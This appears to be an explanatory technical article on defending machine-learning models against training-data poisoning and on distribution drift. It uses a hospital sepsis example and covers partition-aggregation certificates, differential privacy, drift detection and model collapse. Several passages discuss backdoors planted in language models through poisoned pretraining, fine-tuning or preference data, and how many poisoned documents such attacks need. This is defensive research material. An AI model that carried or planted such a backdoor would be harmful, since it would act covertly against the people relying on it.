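Adversarial risk is at least the larger of the instability and the ordinary error rate, and at most their sum. If a model is wrong about 5% of patients and an attacker could change its prediction for 3%, the adversarial risk is between 5% and 8%.

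Under hypothesis stability, the average-case definition for one record, the record to be changed is chosen before the patient arrives. Under prediction stability, the attacker can choose the records to suit the patient, and can change many of them. The nearest-neighbour method is stable on average but has almost no prediction stability, because an attacker who knows a patient's blood results can overwrite one record with a copy of those results and the wrong label. This works for almost any patient, so the instability is close to 100%.

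The majority-label learner, by contrast, is unstable only when the training labels are nearly tied. If 7% of patients have sepsis, a clean sample of 10,000 has about 700 sepsis labels, and an attacker would have to change about 4,300 of the other labels to sepsis to reverse the majority. The learner is therefore prediction-stable for η up to about 0.4, although it misses every case of sepsis.

Prediction stability is an average over ordinary patients, so it does not measure the effect of a backdoor trigger that never appears in ordinary records. A certificate for a particular input avoids this problem because it applies to that input even if it contains the trigger.

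### The best achievable error

Some damage is unavoidable, even with an ideal learner. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 records and 20 rare types of patient, each making up 0.1% of admissions, and the right answer for one type reveals nothing about the others. Each type has about 10 records. An attacker who can change 10 records, and knows which type the next patient belongs to, relabels half of that type's records. The labels for that type are now evenly split, so the learner can only guess. The rare types make up 2% of patients, so the attack causes errors on 1% of all patients, although a learner with clean data could have made none.

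The number of types that a learner has to treat separately corresponds to the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number d of inputs for which the available rules can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. Rules of the form "raise a flag if the white cell count exceeds t" can give one patient either answer, but they can't flag a patient with a count of 8 while clearing one with a count of 15, so their VC dimension is 1. For linear rules with a threshold and 20 measurements per patient, it is 21.

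Hanneke and colleagues prove that, if some available rule makes no errors on clean data, the best achievable adversarial risk is of order dη. One learner keeps the risk below c₁dη for every such distribution, and for some distributions no learner can get below the smaller of c₂dη and 1/100, though the constants c₁ and c₂ are far apart. Both results hold for any sample size above 1/η, so collecting more data with the same poison fraction doesn't improve the guarantee.

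For the linear rules at η = 0.001, dη is 0.021. The bound is useless for large neural networks, because their VC dimension is at least on the order of the number of weights. With 13 billion weights and 250 poisoned documents out of 155 million, dη is about 21,000, which doesn't limit the error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway.

### When no rule fits perfectly

In practice, patients with the same test results often have different diagnoses. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 patients with identical results, each with a 50% chance of having sepsis. No rule based on those results can diagnose new patients correctly more than half the time. In an unpoisoned sample, the number of sepsis labels is usually within 100 of 5,000. An attacker who knows the next patient's diagnosis can therefore change about 100 labels (η = 0.01) to make the majority label wrong for that patient,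 raising the majority-label learner's error from 50% to more than 95%.

Hanneke and colleagues show that every deterministic learner has a similar weakness, because for some distribution an attacker can force its error to at least about twice that of the best rule. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) show in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that a learner can avoid this problem by making random choices. Suppose the learner predicts sepsis with a probability that rises steadily from 0, when 40% of the labels are "sepsis", to 1, when 60% are. Changing 1% of the labels now moves this probability by only 5 percentage points, so the attack raises the error from 50% to about 55%.

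The random learner loses some accuracy on honest data. If 55% of these patients have sepsis, the best rule always predicts sepsis and is wrong 45% of the time. The random learner predicts sepsis 75% of the time and is wrong 47.5% of the time. A more gradual rise in its probability of predicting sepsis would reduce accuracy further, and a steeper one would give the attacker more influence. The best compromise has an excess error (the error beyond that of the best rule) of order √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors. For the linear rules at η = 0.001, √(dη) is 0.145, about seven times dη. More data doesn't help either, because for any learner there is a single distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

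The random choices work just as well if the attacker sees them before poisoning the data. Suppose the learner draws a number u between 0 and 1 and predicts sepsis if its calculated probability exceeds u. The attacker can reverse the prediction only if u lies within 5 percentage points of that probability, on the side toward which the attacker pushes it. A deterministic learner has a fixed threshold, and in the worst case every patient's probability lies exactly on it. This can't happen if the learner draws the threshold at random after the patients are fixed.

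### Partition aggregation

These results concern average error, but a doctor may want a guarantee about one patient. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, provide one by having many models vote. In bagging, one bad record can enter many of the models. Partition aggregation gives each record to only one:

1. A hash function turns each record's contents into a number, which determines which of, say, 100 parts the record joins.
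2. The learner trains a model on each part, with a fixed seed and the records in a fixed order, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Every model votes on the new patient, and the answer with the most votes wins. A fixed rule settles ties.

Suppose the possible answers are sepsis, another infection and no infection, and the votes are 61, 30 and 9. Inserting or deleting one record changes one part, and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from sepsis to the runner-up and cuts the lead by 2. The lead is 31, so after 15 insertions or deletions sepsis still wins, by 46 votes to 45 at worst. In general, the number of insertions or deletions the certificate covers is half the lead, rounded down. If ties go to the runner-up, the lead is reduced by one before halving, which makes no difference here.

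The hospital can use this guarantee without a clean file. If its current file gives 61 votes to 30 and differs from the clean file by at most 15 insertions or deletions, the clean file would have produced the same answer.

Altering a record can count as two changes, because it amounts to deleting the old record and inserting a new one. The new contents may hash to a different part, so two models change. The certificate then covers only 7 altered records. If the hash ignores the label, a relabelled record stays in the same part, and the certificate covers 15 relabelled records. Splitting the file by position would avoid double counting for alterations but fail against insertions, since one extra record at the top could push others across every boundary.

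Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST, 60,000 training images) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10, 50,000). The last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions at which at least half of the test images still had a correct, certified answer.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
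| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

A certificate can cover at most half as many changes as there are parts, so a strong guarantee needs many parts, which leaves each model with little data. The digits are easy enough to classify that models trained on 20 images each can still produce an accurate combined vote. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model has about 50 photographs for ten classes, and the vote is wrong more often than right.

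Hanneke and colleagues use the same idea to achieve an error of order dη. They split the data into about 7ηn parts, so the attacker can reach at most one part in seven. With 10,000 records and η = 0.001, there are 70 parts of about 143 records each, and the attacker can corrupt 10 of the parts. The attacker can make the vote on a patient wrong only if at least 25 of the other 60 models are already wrong. If each model is wrong on 2% of patients, there are on average 1.4 wrong votes per patient, so at most 5.6% of patients can have 25 or more.

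Partition aggregation may be close to the best possible defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the maximum number of poisoned records any learner can withstand is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean records needed to learn the answer. If this is right, partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of the limit when it uses the most data-efficient learner available. The limit would be low for CIFAR-10 whatever the method, because a model needs many photographs to do well on it.

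Training many models doesn't have to take longer than training one. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained on 1.28 million small images and made the networks narrower as the number of parts grew. With 16 parts, training took 2.9 hours instead of the 5.3 hours needed for a single network, but classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14. The guarantee with 16 parts also covers at most 8 changes, which is very few for a dataset of that size.

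### Exact certificates

A guarantee based on counting votes assumes that one bad record is enough to reverse a model's vote. Reversing it may take many more, and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates the number for attacks that only change labels.

One exact certificate against flipped training labels uses extremely wide neural networks because, as the width grows without limit, their predictions match those of a simpler method. That method scores a new image with a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend on the images. The weights are always independent of the labels in one version of the method, and in another they are independent when regularisation is strong enough. With two classes, the best attack is then to flip the labels that contribute most to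 the current prediction, starting with the largest contribution. The number of flips needed to reverse the prediction gives the exact certificate.

A second calculation finds the fewest label flips that could overturn the vote. Suppose 6 models vote for one answer and 4 for another, and ties go to the current winner. An attacker has to make two of the 6 models switch to the other answer. If the two easiest to switch need 40 and 70 flipped labels, or 110 in total, the certificate covers 109 flips, whereas counting votes alone would certify only one.

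With strong regularisation, a few large parts gave higher median certificates than many small ones. On CIFAR-10, the median was 219 flipped labels with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. This fits the ridge regression results, where a strong penalty and a large training set both limited the influence of a single record. Splitting the data removes much of that protection by making each training set smaller. With weak regularisation, increasing the number of parts helped at first.

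These comparisons hold the type of model fixed. Levine and Feizi had already exceeded 219 on CIFAR-10 with a different model and 1,000 parts. They reached a median of 392 flipped labels in a version that lets every model learn from all the images without their labels. Both approaches assume that the images themselves are clean. The newer certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks and are approximate for real ones.

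Other methods exploit the structure of a particular learner. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents a tool that follows one input through all the decision trees that the possible training sets could produce. It tracks ranges of values instead of building each tree. For one image of a seven, the tool took 90 seconds to prove that the answer would stay the same if up to 192 of the training images were malicious, a proof covering about 10⁴³² possible training sets. The tool's proofs are reliable, but it can fail to find one for a prediction that is safe.

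Graphs, such as networks of papers that cite each other, are difficult because they often have few labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that splitting one citation network into 281 parts leaves an average of four labels per part for seven classes. Even with 80 parts, accuracy falls from about 79% to about 40%. The paper proposes having each model generate extra labels and links for its own part, which adds training data without letting a bad record reach another part.

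### Certificates for generated text

Changing one token in a language model's answer alters the context for all later tokens. In Ghitu and Wicker (2026), *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, the models therefore vote on one token at a time, and all of them continue from the winning token. The paper defines two guarantees, stability (no token changes) and validity (the attacker can't cause a specified harmful output). Validity is often easier to guarantee and closer to what users need, because most changes of wording are harmless.

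Ghitu and Wicker tested an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a language model with about 1 billion parameters on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to insert or delete at least 249 examples (0.5% of the dataset) to make the agent choose a different tool. This is almost the maximum for 500 parts, so the models must have voted nearly unanimously. They chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when one graphics processor ran all 500 models in turn. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

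Guarantees for longer text are much weaker. In a second experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split data on people's preferences between pairs of answers into 20 parts and trained models on them. The best voting method guaranteed on average only the first eight or so tokens of an answer against one inserted or deleted example, and about one token against nine. The validity guarantee covered more tokens. The attacker could not force the model to continue a given harmful answer for the first 20 to 25 tokens with one changed example, or for the first 8 or 9 with nine changes.

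Voting also helped against an attack far too large for any certificate to cover. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, so every part contained poisoned examples. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model, but at most 6% of the time against the vote. One possible reason is that splitting the data gives each model only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, even though the poisoned fraction stays the same. This reduction could matter a great deal, because success in the backdoor experiments depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

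### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single person from the output of a calculation. It does so by making the output nearly as likely without that person's record, which is also a form of stability. Training must involve random choices, and the guarantee concerns the probability of each possible model. A learner has differential privacy with parameter ε_DP if, for any training sets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set O of models,

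P(A(S) is in O) ≤ e^(ε_DP) · P(A(S′) is in O)

O could be the set of all models that miss sepsis in a certain patient, or all models with a certain backdoor. Each changed record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(ε_DP), so changing k records can raise it by a factor of at most e^(k·ε_DP).

| Changed records k | Largest factor, ε_DP = 0.1 | Largest factor, ε_DP = 1 |
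|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 22,026 |
| 100 | 22,026 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

If clean training has a 1% chance of producing a model that misses the patient, 10 poisoned records can raise that chance to at most 2.7% when ε_DP is 0.1. When ε_DP is 1, the factor is 22,026, so the bound allows practically any outcome.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) shows that differential privacy sets a minimum number of records an attacker must poison to achieve a given effect. If a cost function measures how far the trained model is from the one the attacker wants, changing k records can't reduce the expected cost below e^(−k·ε_DP) times its original value. A hundredfold reduction therefore takes at least 47 poisoned records at ε_DP = 0.1 and at least 5 at ε_DP = 1. The attacks tested in the paper succeeded when they poisoned enough records, but did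 less damage than the theory allows.

Differential privacy has a considerable advantage over a vote because it covers the whole model, including its response to triggers that nobody has thought of, while a vote certifies one answer at a time. The guarantee also still applies after further training on clean data. However, it only limits how much more likely poisoning can make a bad outcome, so it is most useful when that outcome would be very unlikely without poisoning.

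To train a neural network this way, engineers usually clip each example's gradient and add random noise to the total. This weakens the guarantee slightly, adding a small number δ_DP to the right-hand side of the formula. For k changes, this term grows to k·e^((k−1)·ε_DP)·δ_DP.

Google has used differential privacy throughout the pretraining of a language model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters, trained with ε_DP of at most 2 and δ_DP of about 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers found no sign that it had memorised its training text. But it correctly answered only 52% of a set of easy science questions and 11% of a set of trivia questions, while an ordinary Google model of the same size answered 71% and 40%. Its overall performance was similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

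The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count separately, so an attacker can weaken the guarantee by repeating the same text. If clean training would produce a certain bad behaviour with a probability of one in a million, inserting five poisoned sequences could raise that probability to at most about 2%. With seven, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the pretraining study would fill about 410 sequences. VaultGemma might still resist them, since clipping and noise weaken the influence of every example, but the guarantee doesn't show that it would.

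### Certified but wrong

A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that a limited number of poisoned examples didn't change it. If the hospital's doctors have always missed mild sepsis, all 100 models may learn the same mistake and vote unanimously for "no infection". That prediction would have the strongest possible certificate, covering about 50 insertions or deletions, so a hospital that used certificate strength to judge accuracy would be misled.

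The size of the attack is also an assumption. The vote doesn't show how many records someone has changed, and an attack beyond the limit can produce a large, false majority. The certificate for 15 changes is barely enough even for ordinary accidents. At the usual rate for wrong blood in tube, 10,000 records contain about 10 errors. If each error can move a record to another part, the certificate covers only 7 errors. If the hash uses only a trusted field that the errors don't touch, such as an admission number, it covers 15. Drip contamination would affect about 200 records, which is more than a vote among 100 parts could ever certify.

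Every step of the pipeline has to keep the parts of the training set separate. If engineers fill in missing haemoglobin values with the average of the whole file, a single entry of 1,320 changes the inputs of all 100 models, and the certificate no longer holds. Levine and Feizi found this kind of fault in the code they built on, which adjusted the images with constants calculated from the full training set even when it trained on a subset. They fixed it by calculating the constants separately for each part. A software update that converts units wrongly would be worse, because it could alter all n records at once.

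Wang and Feizi point out that the certificates can also cover backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data. But each certificate applies to only one input, so a certificate for a patient's ordinary record doesn't extend to the same record with a trigger added. Certifying the triggered record requires running the vote on it too.

### How far this reaches for large language models

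Guarantees large enough to be useful already exist for fine-tuning, as the tool-choosing agent shows, but they cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could influence every vote.

Extending the vote to pretraining would greatly reduce quality, because each model would have to be very small. To certify an answer against 250 inserted documents, a developer needs at least 500 parts and a unanimous vote. The 13-billion-parameter model in the pretraining study used 260 billion tokens, or 520 million per part. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters. Training all 500 models would take only about 1/500 of the original computing power, but having them vote on each token would not make up for their small size.

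The agent backdoors that worked best took about 500,000 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens of text. Certifying against that many would require splitting the text into a million parts of about 100,000 tokens each, roughly the length of a novel.

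## Drift between training and use

Certificates and stability bounds limit how much changes to the training data can affect a model. But a model trained on sound data can still fail if the patients it is later used on differ from those in the training data.

### Types of drift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and label. As *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains, it splits into two factors in two equivalent ways:

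P(X, Y) = P(Y given X) · P(X) = P(X given Y) · P(Y)

In the hospital example, P(Y given X) is the risk of sepsis for a patient with certain blood results, and P(X given Y) is the distribution of blood results among patients with sepsis or among those without it. The standard names for drift depend on which factor changes.

| Type | Changes | Stays the same | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | Patients are older, but the same results still mean the same risk |
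| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Sepsis becomes rarer, but septic patients' blood looks as it did before |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X) | P(X), in the pure case | Doctors adopt a broader definition of sepsis |

The categories overlap because label shift usually changes P(Y given X) as well. When sepsis becomes rarer, for example, the same blood results are less likely to indicate it. Usage also varies, and *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses "label shift" for any change in P(Y), whether or not P(X given Y) stays fixed.

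Real changes often combine more than one kind of drift. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* that new clinical practices or coding standards can alter both the inputs and the definition of the outcome. This happened in American hospitals when they switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes.

### Why stability doesn't help

Algorithmic stability concerns changes to the training set S. Under drift, S stays the same and there is only one model, but it makes its errors on a changed population of patients.

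The learner that always returns "no flag" is perfectly stable, but its error rate still rises from 2% to 20% if the share of patients with sepsis does. The bounds on true error don't cover this case, because they assume that new patients come from the same source as the training records. Certificates don't cover it either, because they apply only to changes in those records.

### One scale for drift and corruption

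A different bound applies to a fixed model f. Let P be the distribution of examples in training and Q the distribution in use. Let R_P(f) and R_Q(f) be the expected losses of f under P and Q, and assume the loss lies between 0 and M.

1. The change in expected loss is R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = Σ (Q(z) − P(z)) · ℓ(f, z), where the sum runs over all possible examples z.
2. Let E be the set of examples that are more probable under Q than under P. Only these can add to the sum, and their loss is at most M, so the change is at most M · (Q(E) − P(E)).
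3. No other event has a larger gap between the two probabilities, so Q(E) − P(E) is the total variation distance. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit on a fall in the loss.

Hence

|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ M · TV(P, Q)

Contamination can be measured on the same scale as drift. If a fraction η of examples come from a bad source B, the mixture (1 − η)P + ηB gives any event E a probability that differs from P(E) by η · |B(E) − P(E)|, so the shift is at most η. If drip fluid contaminates 2% of blood samples, the shift is at most 0.02, which is less than the 0.03 shift from a rise in sepsis from 7% to 10% of admissions.

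If the contamination is in the training data, the model changes too. Suppose the learner has unlimited data and always finds the model f with the lowest expected loss on the contaminated source. Moving to the clean source changes the expected loss of any model by at most Mη, so on clean data the loss of f is at most 2Mη higher than that of the best model available. With M = 1 and η = 0.02, that is 0.04. Learners with limited data don't exactly minimize expected loss, so analyzing them also requires a stability bound.

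The bound covers only the average loss. With a shift of 0.02, the model can still fail on every patient in a group that makes up 2% of admissions. The bound also doesn't rule out a backdoor, since a rare trigger contributes almost nothing to the average. The distance is between joint distributions of inputs and labels, so measuring it requires labels. If the inputs keep the same distribution but every label reverses, the distance between the input distributions is 0, while the joint distance can be as high as 1.

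### When sepsis becomes rarer

Suppose the sepsis model flags 90% of patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). The hospital first uses it in intensive care, where 20% of patients have sepsis, and then on ordinary wards, where 2% do. If this is a pure label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For every 1,000 patients:

| | 20% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
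|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 180 | 18 |
| False flags | 40 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 27% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 94.0% | 94.9% |

The model is the same and its accuracy has even risen slightly, but almost three in four flags are now false. Doctors may well start ignoring them. The total variation distance is 0.18, so the error rate can change by at most 18 percentage points. It changes by 0.9 points. The bound is correct but not very informative here, because it covers only the error rate, and the problem is the low share of flags that are right.

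This kind of drift is easy to correct. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to adjust a model's predicted probabilities with Bayes' theorem, without retraining the model. The odds of sepsis before any test fell from 0.25 to about 0.02, so the hospital multiplies the odds in each prediction by 0.082. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 7.5%.

The hospital can estimate the new prevalence from the model's flag rate, without any diagnoses. If a fraction π of patients have sepsis, the model flags a fraction 0.05 + 0.85π of all patients. A flag rate of 6.7% therefore gives π = 0.02.

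All of this depends on the shift being a label shift. Suppose it is a covariate shift instead, where the mix of patients has changed but the risk for each kind of patient has not, so that 82% of flagged patients still have sepsis, as do 2.6% of the others. The flag rate could fall to the same 6.7%, but the true prevalence would then be 7.9%, and scaling down the predictions would be a mistake. The flags alone can't show which shift has happened, so someone has to diagnose some of the new patients. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

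### Detecting drift

A two-sample test compares a batch of old records with a batch of new ones and calculates how often a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance if both came from the same source. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) describes two main ways to use such tests: on the model's inputs or on its predictions.

To compare inputs, analysts can test each measurement separately or train a second classifier to tell old records from new ones. If that classifier does better than chance on records it has not seen, the distributions differ. Its accuracy also gives a minimum size for the shift. With equal numbers of old and new records, no classifier can have an expected accuracy above (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. An accuracy of 60% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.2, apart from sampling error.

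Comparing predictions is simpler, because a model turns hundreds of inputs into one score. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton tested several methods of detecting shift on image datasets with artificial shifts of different sizes. The best method used a pretrained classifier to reduce the images to fewer dimensions, then applied a two-sample test. Classifiers that separate old data from new were more useful for working out what had changed and whether the change was harmful.

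Whether a test detects a shift depends on the size of the shift and the number of patients. When sepsis falls from 20% to 2%, the flag rate falls from 22% to 6.7%, and the change is obvious after about 100 patients. When sepsis rises from 7% to 10%, the flag rate rises from 11.0% to 13.5%, and the gap takes about 600 patients to reach two standard errors. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which tested three methods on X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19, also found that detection depended heavily on sample size. In the same experiments, tracking the model's performance was a poor way to detect that the images had changed.

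The most direct check is to wait for outcomes and compare them with the predictions. In the four clinical systems in *Validation is not enough*, the shortest wait was one to three days, for transfers to intensive care, and the longest was two to eight weeks, for outpatient diagnoses. In all four systems, risk estimates tended to be less accurate in months with more missing inputs, while changes in patient demographics had little association with accuracy. Missing inputs may not have caused the lower accuracy, but a hospital can count them the same day, without waiting for outcomes.

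### Changes that only labels reveal

If doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis and nothing else changes, a drift detector without labels will do no better than chance at detecting the change. It can use only the inputs and quantities calculated from them, including the model's scores, and these all have the same distribution as before. If the detector raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days, it will also raise an alarm on 5% of days after the change.

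*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a world in which the labels "cat" and "dog" have been swapped but the pictures are the same, so looking at the pictures would not reveal the change. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that, for models that rank shares, no way of combining the predicted errors for individual shares detects a change better than chance when only the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated pure concept drift in two fields, and none of its label-free measures changed at all.

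The relationship between inputs and labels may seldom change without some change in the inputs too. A hospital that changes its definition of sepsis will probably also order different tests, and a detector that monitors inputs can pick that up. But the size of the change in the inputs is a poor guide to how much the relationship has changed.

Even with labels, engineers can miss drift if they track only the average loss. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty* cites earlier work showing that no detector based on loss alone can find every concept drift. For example, if a new definition makes the model wrong about 1% of patients and right about another 1% it used to get wrong, its error rate stays the same.

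### False alarms

Drift tests detect change, but many changes are harmless. With a million records, a rise in the flag rate from 22.0% to 22.2% is nearly five standard errors, but it is too small for a doctor to notice. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, and that it matters much less whether a shift is a covariate shift or a label shift.

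Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data every day, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month and produces about 18 in a year. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of any false alarm, however long they run. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a sequential test designed to detect only shifts that increase the model's error. Without labels, the method has to infer that error, so pure concept drift remains a problem.

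*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) measures the trade-off between detecting harmful shifts and avoiding false alarms for a type of model pretrained to make predictions from tables. The original detector raised an alarm on 80% of harmful shifts, but also on 50% of harmless ones. When the researchers added a second test and required both to be positive, the detector raised an alarm on 77% of harmful shifts and only 17% of harmless ones. On one set of hospital readmission data, the false alarm rate fell from 100% to 0%.

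As with sepsis alarms, the share of drift alarms that are correct depends on how common harmful cases are. If one shift in ten is harmful, those average rates imply that only 15% of the original detector's alarms are correct. Adding the second test raises this to 33%, but two alarms in three would still lead someone to investigate a harmless change.

### How fast models decay

*Validation is not enough* followed its four systems for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds. The table compares results before deployment with results from the seventh month of use onward.

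| Task | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope, ideally 1, shows whether differences between predicted risks are the right size. With the sepsis model's slope at 0.69, when the model puts one patient's odds ten times higher than another's, the real ratio is about five. In the first six months the model's AUROC fell by only 0.01, but its slope had already dropped to 0.86. A hospital that monitored only how well the model ranked patients would have thought it was fine, even though any decision based on a fixed risk threshold was already going wrong.

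A model may be poorly calibrated on later patients even when its inputs show no significant change. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, a smaller study, tested an unchanged model on 152 later patients. Neither the inputs nor the rate of severe thirst had changed significantly, and the AUROC was 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58. With so few patients, the study could have missed a real change in the inputs. The low slope could also come from overfitting in the original model rather than drift.

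Many studies estimate decay by training on old records and testing on newer ones. Xiong and colleagues did this for models that predict suicide attempts from health records at a group of Massachusetts hospitals between 2005 and 2021. They measure ageing as the share of a model's advantage over guessing that disappears:

(AUROC of a new model − AUROC of the old model) / (AUROC of a new model − 0.5)

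Over eight years, models trained on a single year's data had a loss of roughly 17%, which is the loss when a new model scores 0.80 and an old one 0.75. Models trained on all earlier years lost 12.1%, and the researchers' own method, designed for a range of plausible futures, lost 7.65%. Another method lost only 5.16%, but mainly because it performed worse to begin with, so a slow decline alone is not a reason to choose a method.

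Some hospital models lose accuracy more slowly. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong predicted deaths in 2018. A model trained on 2008 patients scored 0.852 and one trained on 2017 patients scored 0.878, so the older model was about 7% worse by the measure used above. The model trained on 2013 data scored highest.

At the other extreme, a model can become worse than guessing. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* describes models built to predict which callers would hang up. Models trained before a staffing change scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on later calls. Ranking the callers in the opposite order would have given 0.62 to 0.68, so the models had learned a real pattern that had since reversed. Adding data on how the centre was operating raised one model's score to 0.715.

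Holzinger and Colletti tested how the type of model affects decay. They trained image classifiers to identify sex from American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013, using photographs up to a certain year for training and later ones for testing. Convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns, fell from about 93% accuracy to 79%. A simple network without that design fell only from 69% to 62%. When sorting scientific abstracts by topic, most models lost about 3 points of AUROC.

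They conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust. This is true if robustness is measured by how much accuracy fell, but the convolutional networks were still 17 points better on average in later years. They lost their lead only in the most distant years, when every model was close to guessing. For anyone who retrains every few years, the more accurate model is probably still the better choice.

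Decay can also be sudden. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of processor and memory use in 16 time series and found errors that were mostly steady but occasionally jumped. In such a system, retraining on a fixed schedule would often be unnecessary and would sometimes come too late.

### Retraining on a model's own output

Retraining on recent data is the obvious remedy for drift, and it is hard to improve on. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, compared a language model trained once on news from January 2012 with one updated every month. The model that was not updated had about 30% higher perplexity. On several tasks, they also tried to predict a model's future parameters from its past versions, but no method consistently did better than using the latest version.

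But recent data may contain the old model's mistakes. Suppose the hospital's doctors diagnose sepsis only in patients the model flags. If the model's sensitivity is 90%, a tenth of sepsis cases enter the records as "no sepsis". If the next model finds 90% of the kind of case recorded as sepsis and none of the kind the old model missed, it finds only 81% of real cases. If this pattern continues, the fifth model finds 59%, though each one appears 90% sensitive in its own test.

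Models that generate text or images can enter a similar loop when their output ends up in the training data of later models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the result model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and varies much less. The causes are limited samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training.

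When each model is trained on the previous model's output, limited sample size alone can cause rare records to disappear. A type of record that occurs once in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000. If it is absent, a model that reproduces the sample's frequencies perfectly will never generate it, so no later model can learn it. Shumailov and colleagues also prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

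Total collapse can take a long time. With 100 samples per generation, the variance typically halves about every 69 generations, and with 10,000 samples about every 6,900. *Position* (2025) makes the same point about a similar model, in which the time to total collapse grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Taken at face value, the model implies that total collapse poses "virtually no present threat". Rare cases can still disappear in the first generation, long before total collapse.

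#### Keeping the original data

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on real text, which reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then fine-tuned each new generation on text generated by the previous one. These models did worse than the one trained on real text, though their perplexity stayed well below 115. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, the decline was minor. Those runs also used ten passes through the data instead of five, so they aren't exactly comparable with the runs that kept no original text.

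Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that replacing old data is unrealistic because old web pages mostly stay online as new ones appear. They compare replacement and accumulation in linear regression, where each generation's outputs add new noise. If all data accumulate, generation i supplies only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. These terms never total more than π²/6, or about 1.64.

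| What each generation trains on | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic data | 10 | 100 |
| Only the latest synthetic data, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
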